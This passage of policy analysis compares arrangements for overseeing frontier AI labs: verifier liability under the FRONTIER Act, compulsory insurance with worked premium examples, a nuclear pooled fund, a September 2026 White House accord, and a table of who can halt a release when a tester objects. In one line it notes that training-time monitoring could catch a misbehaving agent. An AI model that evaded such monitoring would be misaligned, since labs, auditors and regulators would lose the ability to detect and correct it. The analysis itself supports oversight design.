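An insurer loses money if it wrongly decides that a lab is safe, but the FRONTIER Act would protect verifiers from lawsuits over a catastrophe even if they had been careless. The exception is wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury. Few small organisations would take the job without some protection, but the bill's version would leave a verifier with only its licence and reputation to lose.

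If the law required labs to have insurance before releasing a model, insurers would set conditions and check whether labs met them, and could stop a release by refusing cover. This would address labs' weak incentives to take precautions without asking officials to choose which ones. Whether it would make labs safer depends on several factors.

First, courts must be willing to hold labs liable, because a liability insurer pays only what the lab owes. If a jury decides a lab took reasonable care, the victims get nothing and neither the lab nor the insurer loses much. The policy also has to cover the catastrophes that matter. Insurers often exclude acts of war, for example, and might argue that a foreign state's use of a stolen model was one.

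The premium must also depend on the precautions the lab takes. Suppose a lab has a 2 percent yearly chance of an accident costing $500 million, and a $2 million precaution would halve that chance. A rich lab without insurance would buy the precaution because it saves $5 million in expected losses. A fully insured lab with a fixed premium would save nothing by buying it, so insurance would make the lab less careful. If the insurer lowered the premium by $5 million for labs that took the precaution, the insured lab would buy it too.

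Finally, the insurer must be able to pay. An insurer with $1 billion might sell $10 billion of cover against a catastrophe that has a 1 percent chance of happening each year. It should expect $100 million in claims a year, but its owners expect to lose only $10 million, because they can't lose more than the $1 billion. They could charge $50 million a year, hardly inspect the lab and probably make money for a decade. Labs would prefer this insurer to a stricter and more expensive one. Regulators would have to require enough capital, but they already do this for other kinds of insurance, and it doesn't take expertise in AI.

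The insurance system for American nuclear operators is a possible model for covering larger sums. Each operator must carry about $500 million of private insurance, and if an accident costs more, all the operators contribute to a shared fund that brings the total to roughly $16 billion. Each company therefore has a financial reason to care about safety at the others' plants. Their mutual insurer also considers INPO's ratings when it sets premiums.

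A similar fund could give careful AI labs a reason to press careless ones to improve. But insurers can judge a reactor from decades of inspections and minor faults, and they have much less evidence about how likely a model is to help cause a pandemic. Insurance is more promising for hacking, where smaller incidents are frequent enough for insurers to learn from claims.

### The White House accord

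The accord of September 29, 2026, leaves nearly everything to the six companies that signed it. Mascellino describes its four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use. An internal team should check that the controls work, and an external auditor should also test them. An independent committee of the board should receive reports from all of these people and make sure the company fixes any problems.

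The accord applies during training, so it could catch a misbehaving agent long before release. The board committee might also help when worried researchers conflict with their managers, since the people who run the controls could report to someone above those managers. Both are advantages over a check made only just before launch.

The companies have since added deadlines. By December 31, each is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aims to have its board committee meet. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

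An auditor could therefore start a month before the company has settled the standards. This could be useful if the auditor helps to make them stricter. But each company will choose its own auditor and write at least part of the standards the auditor applies. Responsible Care's members also hired outside certifiers, and researchers found no significant effect on accidents.

According to Mascellino, Trump told reporters that the accord was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves. The accord creates no new legal requirements, although its signatories acknowledge that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Until then, a dissatisfied auditor can complain to the board or resign. Microsoft and Amazon, which also develop large models, have not signed the accord.

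### If the lab and the tester disagree

In the case of the virus, the tester's objection would have very different effects under these arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who would learn of the objection | Who could stop the release because of it |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | The lab, and the public if the tester is free to publish | Only the lab |
| European code | The AI Office, if the tester is the lab's independent evaluator | The Commission, but it need not approve the model first |
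| FRONTIER Act | The Commerce Department, if the tester is the lab's verifier, and later the public | The Commerce Secretary, if the risk is imminent |
| Anthropic's framework | The public, if the tester is the lab's evaluator | An agency, possibly only through a court |
| OpenAI's blueprint | The public, if the tester is CAISI | Only the lab |
| Compulsory insurance | The insurer, if the tester works for it | The insurer, by refusing cover |
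| White House accord | The board committee, if the tester is the lab's auditor | Only the lab |

Whether a tester's objection can stop the release depends largely on the tester's official role. British government testers could not stop it under any of these arrangements and would have to persuade the lab or someone with the power to act. The Commission could order a lab to withdraw a model that runs on the lab's own servers, but an order issued a week after the lab published the weights would come too late.

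Giving the tester a veto would stop many safe models, even if the tester were good. Suppose that 10 of every 100 new models are too dangerous to release, and that a lab recognises 8 of them but clears the other 2 along with the 90 safe models. A tester that catches 90 percent of dangerous models and objects to 10 percent of safe ones would object, on average, to 1.8 of those 2 dangerous models and 9 of the safe ones, so five out of every six objections would be wrong.

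Stopping a release after every objection would still be worthwhile if releasing a dangerous model did more than five times as much harm as stopping a safe one. A delay of a few weeks easily meets this condition for a model that might help someone start a pandemic. A permanent ban might not, especially if defenders could have used the model to develop vaccines.

A second tester could make better use of those weeks. If it were as accurate as the first and made independent errors, it would confirm the objection to 1.6 of the dangerous models and 0.9 of the safe ones. Nearly two-thirds of the confirmed objections would be right, and 8 of the 9 safe models would go ahead after a short delay. The gain would be smaller if both testers used the same methods, because they would tend to raise the same false alarms.

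The FRONTIER Act's 45-day provisional order comes close to this arrangement, but the lab could argue that no catastrophe was imminent because nobody knew of an attacker who wanted the model. Anthropic's temporary remedies have a similar condition. An insurer could ask for a second test before agreeing to cover the model. Under SB 53, OpenAI's blueprint or the White House accord, the lab would wait only if it chose to.
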